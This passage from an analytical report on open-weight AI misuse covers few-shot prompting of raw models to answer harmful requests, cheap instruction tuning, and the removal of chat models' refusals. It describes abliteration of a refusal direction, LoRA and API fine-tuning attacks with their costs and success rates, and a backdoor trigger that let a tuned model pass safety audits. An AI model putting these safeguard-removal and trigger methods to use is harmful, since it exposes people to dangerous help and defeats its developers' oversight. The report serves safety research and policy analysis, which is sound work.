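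The experiment is good evidence that difficulty of use did not keep these models from answering. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the answers could do, partly because the average scores combine relevance with depth and detail. With a bare question, Llama-2-7B already scored 3.93 for relevance, so it usually at least attempted what the user wanted. Its answers were thin, scoring 2.01 for depth and 2.18 for detail. The handwritten examples raised these scores to 3.93 and 3.52, but raised relevance only to 4.44. Depth and detail account for more than half of the total improvement, and relevance for about 8%. The plain examples produced higher relevance than the handwritten ones on all five models, so it was easy to get a raw model to go along with a harmful request, and skill was needed mainly to get a full answer.

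Using the average to measure risk also makes some refusals look riskier than some attempts to help. With URIAL, Llama-2-70B scored 1.22 for relevance, so nearly all its answers refused or missed the point. But they scored 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy, which brought the average to 3.29. Answers to bare questions averaged 3.13, although they scored 3.55 for relevance. A would-be misuser would surely prefer the answers to the bare questions. Relevance and detail are probably better guides to risk than the average, although they don't show whether an answer would work.

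The comparison with fine-tuned chat models is also uneven, because those models were prompted without examples. Their low relevance scores at the larger sizes (3.28 for 13B and 3.14 for 70B) may mean that fine-tuning left some refusals in place. They weren't tested with the raw models' prompt, so the experiment can't show whether prompting a raw model works better than fine-tuning a chat model.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the answers. They revised its scoring instructions until people approved of 87.5% of its explanations, but no subject experts checked whether the answers were correct. This hardly matters for hate speech, because the text itself does the harm. For malware or physical harm, a confident answer with one serious mistake could be useless, and GPT-4 might miss the mistake just as the user might. The researchers also didn't compare the answers with what a search engine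 would find, so the scores provide little evidence about uplift.

Wang and colleagues make a claim about "almost anyone", but their study included no human users. The researchers knew how few-shot prompting works and wrote the best examples themselves. On Llama-2-7B, the plain examples produced less than 60% of the improvement that the handwritten ones did. A beginner might do even worse, and human trials are needed to find out how beginners prompt. But one skilled person can share a prompt as easily as a tuned model, so the claim may still hold even if few people could have written the examples.

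All five models date from 2023 and have at most 70 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues called for tests on newer and larger ones. They found similar scores across the three sizes of Llama 2 and concluded that size made little difference to the risk. But clarity and factuality scores were already above 4.6, so GPT-4's rating scale may have left little room for a larger model's extra knowledge to show. That knowledge is what would matter for the most dangerous tasks.

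### Raw models that refuse

Wang and colleagues wrote that raw models rarely reject requests, because they have had no safety training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made the stronger claim that raw models do not refuse harmful requests. It also reported that the internal signal behind refusals in chat models was already present in raw models, where it was stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

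*Base LLMs refuse too* challenged this view by giving 100 harmful requests to three raw models. On average, the models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions. The raw models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so they were not turning down everything. The paper counted refusals by looking for stock opening phrases such as "I cannot", so it probably missed some.

Commenters suspected that the models were not truly raw, pointing to Qwen's use of instruction data and Google's filtering of unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data. Both models also came after ChatGPT, so they may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT output on the web. These explanations fit the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, much less well, because its web data predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and when the researchers strengthened its internal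 refusal signal, its responses were often statements that it did not understand or could not help. One of the researchers later tried Pythia 12B, a raw model with openly published training data, and it refused 13% of requests. When the prompt opened with a line describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused every request, although many of these refusals were also statements of incompetence.

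The Pythia result suggests that the dispute over purity is partly irrelevant. If a model infers what kind of document it is continuing, refusals are likely in a conversation with a polite assistant, whether or not anyone trained the model to refuse. URIAL has the same effect. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama-2-70B's safety score from 1.50 to 4.96, helped by an example in which the assistant steers a user away from hurting a friend. On Wang and colleagues' harmful questions, it lowered the relevance of the answers to nearly the minimum.

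Refusal rates vary widely between raw models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B on one set of harmful requests.

*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports that another raw model, Falcon3-7B-Base, does not refuse at all. A classifier labeled 73% of its outputs unsafe, but a large part of those were degenerate text rather than help. Neither study scored how useful the answers were, so they do not change Wang and colleagues' main result. But they show that counting refusals, or even unsafe outputs, is a poor measure of how much help a person would get.

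Some developers have started to put refusals into raw models deliberately. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on data that included conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests, and educational texts on why such requests are wrong. Raw models follow instructions poorly, so the researchers tested it by giving it the beginnings of harmful texts. It completed 11% of them harmfully, compared with 44% for a model with ordinary pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a fall from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a second version, after adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text.

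The claim that raw models lack safeguards is therefore too broad, since many have some tendency to refuse, by accident or by design. How much this protects against few-shot prompting is a separate question. *Base LLMs refuse too* notes that small edits to a prompt can greatly change a raw model's output, and mentions separate evidence that raw Llama-2-7B refuses some requests. Wang and colleagues' scores give a rough upper limit on how often it refused in their experiment. A refusal scores 1 for relevance and no answer scores above 5, so an average of 3.93 means that at most 27% of the answers to bare questions were refusals. With the handwritten examples, at most 14% were.

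Refusals that come from pretraining might hold up better in newer models, and someone should repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment on those models. But even if one model's refusals held up, they would protect only that model, and people who want to misuse a raw model can choose which one to download. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, for example, has no built-in alignment, according to its model card, because the company wanted to give researchers a model like that.

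## What does it take to turn a raw model into an assistant or an agent?

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so somebody has to supply a good prompt every time. Fine-tuning changes the weights once, and everyone who uses the model afterwards benefits. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned a small raw model into a passable assistant for less than $600. An agent, which works through a long task on its own, also needs a scaffold, meaning software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions mostly makes it easier to use, while scaffolds and some newer kinds of training also make it more capable.

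### A small tuned model against a large raw one

OpenAI's contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the full-size raw GPT-3, which had taken about 130 times as much computing to pretrain. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of requests to GPT-3. Adding the winner's text narrowed the gap, but the contractors still usually preferred the full-size InstructGPT. Most of the test requests came from people who were already using InstructGPT, which might have favoured it, but Ouyang and colleagues got much the same result with requests that customers had written for GPT-3.

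When OpenAI tuned GPT-3, the kind of example mattered more than the number. It trained one version on about 13,000 of its own demonstrations and two others on public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The versions trained on the public collections were slightly worse than the one trained on demonstrations, and only about as good as raw GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. The public collections leaned towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

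### A thousand examples, or $600

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples would be enough to turn a raw model into an assistant. They trained the raw 65-billion-weight LLaMA on exactly 1,000 requests with good answers, using no reinforcement learning or human rankings of outputs. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The set was about as long as six novels.

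Crowd workers compared this model, LIMA, with commercial chatbots on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with the full InstructGPT process. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 fulfilled the request, including 25 that were excellent.

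LIMA's training examples contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test chats it failed to do what the user asked within three exchanges. Raw models with the URIAL prompt had similar trouble with follow-up questions. Adding 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training data cut its failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In separate tests on a smaller LLaMA, more varied requests and better answers both helped, but using up to 16 times as many examples from a single source made no difference. Zhou and colleagues warned that writing good examples takes a lot of thought, and that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product.

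In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used a language model, DaVinci003, to write most of their training examples. Starting from 175 examples written by people, it produced 52,000 requests with answers for under $500. They then trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on these to make Alpaca, which took three hours on eight rented chips and cost under $100. Five students on the team compared answers from Alpaca and DaVinci003 without knowing which model had written which, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and DaVinci003's in 89.

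In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the software developer Simon Willison called the lack of instruction tuning the LLaMA models' biggest weakness. Stanford addressed it within weeks of the models' release. The $600 cost of Stanford's tuning leaves out pretraining LLaMA, developing DaVinci003 and the researchers' time. The whole project took less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Anyone who copied the method could skip most of that time. The prices date from early 2023. Computing has since become cheaper, so they are probably an upper limit for a model of that size today.

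Taori and colleagues soon took down their public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters. By then they had already published the method, data and code. They acknowledged that the method would also help bad actors, but argued that it was so simple that publishing the data and code added minimal risk. If so, LLaMA's difficulty of use was a safeguard only until someone described a fairly obvious way around it.

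Neither project gave its model much training to refuse. LIMA's 1,000 examples included 13 in which the answer wholly or partly declined a request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Somebody who builds an assistant from a raw model chooses the training examples and can leave out the refusals.

### Does tuning add ability?

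Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. OpenAI had said something similar when it described InstructGPT as "unlocking" what GPT-3 could already do. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who publishes a raw model has published nearly all of the chat model's ability and left out only the tuning, which costs little.

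Much of the early evidence came from people's preferences, which are a poor measure of ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned raw models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, much as Stanford had done with DaVinci003's. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the tuned models did no better than the raw ones, and sometimes worse. Tuning a larger raw model improved the results, but adding more imitation data did not.

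The tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's style without its accuracy. Asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one of them gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could miss such errors, and so could someone trying to misuse the model. Alpaca made similar errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

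These results mostly support the hypothesis, since they suggest that broad tuning adds little besides style. They are also evidence that a cheap copy won't match the model it imitates. Narrow imitation worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues tuned models on about 6,000 factual questions of one type, accuracy on that type rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models learned new facts or got better at recalling old ones. Either way, someone who wants help with one subject may get more from tuning than someone who wants a general assistant.

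Arguments over the hypothesis tend to stall because "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task, at a level of performance δ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

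C(task, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would have to be very long. One that can call on a model's weights, θ, may be short. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference between the two:

I(task, δ; θ) = C(task, δ) − C(task, δ | θ)

The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small change to the weights, so all the usual ways of adapting a model can be compared by program length. Under the hypothesis, many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

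Nobody can calculate the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that worked. They tested three models of 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance out of a raw model typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Once the developers had tuned a model, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance.

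This is close to a measurement of usability friction, but the researchers counted only the length of the finished program, not the effort of finding it. Even a short prompt can be hard to find.

Besides exposing abilities a model already has, tuning can change them, sometimes for the worse. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that tuning changed weights in the early layers of models and affected the quality of their judgments, not just the format of their answers. In some models, less of the relevant information was available at the point where the answer begins. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training.

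### Reinforcement learning and new abilities

A newer kind of tuning is the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. The model attempts problems that software can check, usually in mathematics or programming, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

They usually test this by letting the model try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

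1 − (1 − p)^k

If training improves a model's score with one attempt per problem but not with 256, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without becoming able to solve new ones. Early studies found this pattern, and in some the score with many attempts fell. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the pattern to the model learning from its own attempts, which leaves no successful reasoning to reinforce on problems it never solves.

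In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same fall but interpreted it differently. They trained a raw 7-billion-weight mathematics model from Alibaba. Late in training, its average score on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. The trained model solved some problems that the raw model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the raw model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight practice attempts, its 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the raw model's.

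A model can fail a problem 256 times in a row and still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will fail 256 in a row about 77% of the time, so some "new" abilities may be ones the model already had but very rarely showed. This makes little practical difference to a user, because few people would make a thousand attempts and fewer still could pick out the one right answer.

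Making a model more reliable on small steps can also give it what looks like a new ability. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a problem takes five steps and a raw model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 400 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities in roughly this way, by improving simple sub-tasks until the model can chain them together. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but did by the end.

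*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of training depends on what the raw model can already do. If the model sometimes succeeds, training makes it more reliable and may let it solve problems that were just beyond its reach. The survey also cites evidence that learning from a stronger model's answers adds ability. This seems to conflict with Gudibande and colleagues' results, but the quality of the examples may explain the difference. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does.

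A raw model sometimes lacks abilities that the finished product has. The gap is probably small for everyday questions and larger for long reasoning in subjects where software can check the answer. Most practical advice, harmful or not, is harder to check automatically.

### Training less than 1% of a model

Stanford's training run adjusted every weight in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. That takes much more memory than running the model, because the software must store several extra numbers for each weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on.

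A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million values. At a rank of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 values, or 0.4% as many. Their product is as large as W, so adding the two is simple, but it can change W in only 16 independent directions. For many purposes that is enough. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues cite results on GPT-3 in which LoRA cut the number of trained values about ten-thousandfold and appeared to work as well as training them all.

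The add-on is also small enough to share easily. In the example, B and A take up about half a megabyte, while W takes up 134 megabytes. People can also divide the work of tuning. Researchers have combined a model tuned for a language with another tuned for a task, and the result could do the task in that language.

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. Models commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Reducing this to four bits leaves only 16 possible values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the values are 0.1 apart, for example, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. The errors are small and largely cancel out, and the model usually works almost as well. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Within weeks of Alpaca's release, a Stanford graduate published a LoRA version that could reportedly run on a Raspberry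 Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The Stanford Daily reported that a Raspberry Pi with 4 gigabytes of memory cost $55.

Rounded weights are hard to train because a training step is often smaller than the gap between two permitted values, so rounding erases it. Combining the two methods solves this by keeping W frozen in its rounded form and training B and A at higher precision. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues report that this cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. Stanford used eight 80-gigabyte chips to tune a model with 7 billion weights. At four bits each, the weights of a model ten times as large take up about 35 gigabytes and fit on one of those chips.

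All of this works on chat models as well as raw ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that even tuning a chat model for a harmless task can weaken its refusals.

### What the same weights can do with a scaffold

By default, a language model takes in one piece of text and puts out another. This suits answering questions, but not tasks that have many parts or require trial and error. A scaffold adds the structure those tasks need. AutoGPT, a popular early example from 2023, prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into smaller tasks, stored and ranked them, and had the model carry them out one by one with internet access. Other scaffolds show the model the result of its last attempt and prompt it to identify what to change, or save working code for it to reuse.

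Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare such improvements with each other and with simply building a bigger model. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer spends an amount of computing C on pretraining and then adds an improvement. If it would have taken C′ to reach the same score by pretraining alone, the gain is

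C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the improvement helps as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining would. The researchers worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, so many of their figures are lower limits.

| Improvement | Where it helped | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT tuning | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | 0.31% | 1 |
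| InstructGPT tuning | Many standard language tests | None | 0.31% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting | A set of language tests | Over 26 | None | 5 to 50 |
| Calculator, search and other tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser | Answering questions | Over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Maths word problems | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Agent scaffold | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 |

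(OpenAI's own figures put the cost of tuning InstructGPT nearer 1.8% of pretraining, which is still small.)

The two InstructGPT rows in the table separate usability from ability most clearly. Tuning improved how well the model did what people asked by as much as thousands of times more pretraining would have, but it brought no gain on many tests of ability. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the 3,900-fold figure is generous, because it measures the same preferences that OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy. On three tests, including one for truthfulness, the gain was more than 130-fold.

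In the other rows that involve tools or software, these additions let the same weights achieve more. The tool-using model had fewer than 7 billion weights, yet it beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 at facts, arithmetic and dates. It showed no significant improvement in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. In the last row, GPT-3.5 in a scaffold that wrote, tested and revised its code beat GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5.

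Individual figures can be badly wrong. A high gain may only mean that more pretraining hardly helps on that test, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. For the same agent scaffold, Davidson and colleagues also calculated a gain of about 400 on a question-answering test, but from only two data points. The gains probably don't multiply when someone combines several methods. For many agent tasks the measure makes no sense, because a bare model cannot browse a website or operate a laboratory robot however much pretraining it has had.

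The agents of 2023 were clumsy. In one set of tests that Davidson and colleagues describe, agents could usually search a computer for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet. One researched a person online and drafted a personalised phishing email, but made several critical mistakes. These failures are a poor guide to agents in 2026, because models have improved a lot and developers now train them to use tools and work in loops, so they rely less on the scaffold. The comparisons of the same weights with and without help are more likely to hold up, though the size of the gains will have changed.

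One way to tell whether a change made a model easier to use or more capable is to ask whether a skilled and patient person could have got the same result from the raw model alone. They probably could have got most of what InstructGPT added, but they couldn't have got live information from the web, because it isn't in the weights.

Repeated attempts fall somewhere between the two. Picking the best of 100 answers works only if at least one is good, so the model could already produce a good answer. The software contributes by asking 100 times and choosing among the answers. In the example above, a second, specially trained model chose the answer, and a 6-billion-weight model with this help beat a tuned 175-billion-weight model without it.

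One person could train a model to recognise incoherent posts and share it with every bot operator. The model could then take over the work of reading every post, which had looked hard to share. It is much harder to build a reliable checker for practical advice in a specialised field, where the person asking may not be able to judge the answer either.

### ChatGPT

A better interface can matter as much as a better model. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free website where people could type to a model that OpenAI described as a sibling of InstructGPT. Developers had already been able to use closely related models through OpenAI's programming interface for months.

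ChatGPT was easier to access and use than OpenAI's earlier models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that for most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI chose users of its programming interface from a waiting list, which had started with its own employees and their contacts. OpenAI dropped the list in November 2021, but the interface was still a paid service for developers. ChatGPT was free, and people could use it without knowing how to program or write prompts. Within months, they had posted so many of their conversations online that Gudibande and colleagues could draw on about 90,000 from one sharing website.

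The launch does not isolate the effect of usability, because OpenAI removed the price at the same time as it simplified the interface, and it had also tuned the model for conversation. Nobody can say how much each change contributed. But a large jump in ability cannot be the main explanation, because similar models had been available all year to a much smaller group.

ChatGPT's popularity also made other models easier to tune, because users posted their conversations with it online. Gudibande and colleagues collected these conversations from the web, without using OpenAI's service, and trained raw LLaMA models on them. The tuned models stayed on task, whereas the raw ones had often failed to follow instructions.

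## How does further training remove a chat model's refusals?

Removing a chat model's refusals is much cheaper than making a raw model useful. Stanford spent just under $600 in 2023 to make Alpaca from a raw model with 7 billion weights. A year later, researchers removed the refusals of a chat model ten times that size for less than $2.50. Someone who downloads a chat model gets its instruction tuning for free and only has to undo the safety training. The altered model usually keeps most of its ability, though models that reason at length before answering seem to lose more.

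### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety training changes how a model behaves but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes evidence that a model trained to be less toxic kept its ability to write toxic text and only learned to bypass it. The paper also cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up only about 3% of a model and are separate from the ones that make it useful.

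The change is also concentrated at the start of the answer. An ordinary chat model has to start either answering or declining in its first few words, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) cites evidence that safety training mainly affects those words. Lin and colleagues found something similar for tuning in general. If further training makes "I cannot" an unlikely opening, the model will most likely answer, using what it learned in pretraining. A few examples can be enough because they don't need to teach the model anything about the subject.

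The best-known account of refusal is based on a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found a direction connected with refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models by comparing the model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests. Erasing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

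Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, (3, 4), and the second measured how strongly the model tended to refuse. Erasing the refusal direction would give (3, 0), leaving the first number, and whatever it represents, unchanged.

People can make this change permanent by editing the weights, which is often called abliteration. This needs no training run and no examples of harmful answers, so it isn't strictly further training. The researchers put the computing cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-weight model. On 159 harmful requests, the edit succeeded about 80% of the time with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. With Llama-2 70B, it succeeded only 4% of the time when the researchers used Meta's default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines, but 63% of the time without that prompt, which anyone with the weights can leave out.

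Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including some that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. But adding any of these directions made a model refuse more of every kind of request, so their effects were similar and differed mainly in the style of refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. These remaining refusals would hardly hinder a misuser, who gains nothing when a model pretends it can do something it can't.

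*Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A prompt can suppress the refusal, so the model may help with a request that its internal activity still marks as harmful.

### From hundreds of hours to minutes

Before anyone had published the refusal direction, researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on a few harmful requests with full answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The share of answers scoring 5 rose from 1.8% to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with either fifty or a hundred. By comparison, developers use thousands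 or even millions of examples in safety tuning, according to Qi and colleagues.

The method also worked on a much larger model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this with one chip and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused five of them. The altered model also became much more willing to help with copyright violations, which the training examples had not covered. Lermen and colleagues chose not to publish the altered weights, their dataset or their exact method.

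That restraint probably caused little delay. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, the process took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for Llama 3 70B, and took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents for the 8-billion-weight version. Newer methods were three to five times faster.

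These prices don't include the skill required, but only one person needs that skill. *Badllama 3* points out that whoever does the work can share the result as an add-on of less than 100 megabytes, which others can attach to their own copies of the model.

Developers have had two more years to improve their safety training since then, and some people who remove refusals say that the original editing method increasingly fails on new models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release. After an automated search with a fixed budget, Young counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. With methods based on refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older one's to 37 points higher. With a different kind of edit, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points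 higher.

Some newer models resisted editing, but others from the same period were no harder to edit, or were easier. The second set of figures comes from a single run per model, and a patient attacker could search for longer than Young did. The results still count against the hope that refusals will become durable simply because developers keep improving their models.

### Closed models that customers can train

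GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, so Qi and colleagues never had its weights. OpenAI let customers upload examples, trained a private version of the model on them and kept the result on its own computers. Google and Anthropic have offered similar services. A customer who misuses such a service gets a model that is easy to use without setting up any hardware, but the company can screen the examples, filter the model's output and close the account.

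Screening training examples did not work well in 2023. OpenAI's checks did not stop Qi and colleagues from training on openly harmful examples. They also wrote ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful, and none of the screening tools they tried flagged any of them. Training on these ten raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the top harmfulness score from zero to 87%. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples lowered the rate from 92% to 23%, but did not restore the original level of safety.

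Testing a customer's model after training can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained one version that gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to 4% of ordinary test requests, but to 63% when the request contained a secret trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model was nearly as safe as the original.

In February 2025 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, fine-tuned four newer models (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025, *Illusory Safety*). Three were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it tuned through the companies' own services. The fourth was an open-weight model with 70 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request in a standard harmful set, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards,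 all four scored over 80%. The score reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the DeepSeek model answered every request at least seven times.

Murphy and colleagues thought a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models, and complained that developers barely seemed to be trying. These results apply to the services as of early 2025, and a company can add such a filter at any time.

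### Bigger models have more to reveal

Refusals matter more when a model has more dangerous knowledge to withhold. FAR.AI measured how much they were holding back in two families of open-weight models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous subjects that the model gets right. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference between a model's effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards.

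On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama-3 family rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. If we use 95% for both the smallest and the largest model, effective dangerous capability after removal rises from 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52 to 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81. With refusals intact, it stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size. Tests of the original models would therefore have missed almost all of the growth in what the models could be made to reveal.

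The measure is crude. Each question has four options, so a model guessing at random would get about 25% right and, with 95% compliance, score 0.24. More importantly, Dombrowski and colleagues did not check whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. They acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models answer these less accurately than the harmless questions. They also tested only the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, and none of the models had safeguards designed to survive further training (tamper resistance). The result does support the simpler point that larger models contain more knowledge, which remains after their refusals are removed.

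### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning a chat model for an innocent purpose can also weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 52,000 requests and answers that Stanford had used to make Alpaca. The share of harmful requests that drew answers with the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, another popular set of harmless examples, had a slightly smaller effect. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns new material, or practice at being helpful may work against refusing.

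The size of the effect is hard to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the same two collections. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. All the tuned models complied with more harmful requests than the originals, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, two copies that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of requests. Even a single tuned model could refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. A researcher who trains and tests only one copy could easily mistake this random variation for a difference in safety.

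Another problem with this experiment is that Fraser and colleagues describe both open-weight models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the raw versions. If they tested those, what looks like a loss of safety may partly be a raw model learning to follow instructions. That would also fit their finding that training Llama on its own answers to the same questions increased compliance much less. They attribute this to the lack of new content, but a raw model's own answers are also poor examples of how to follow instructions.

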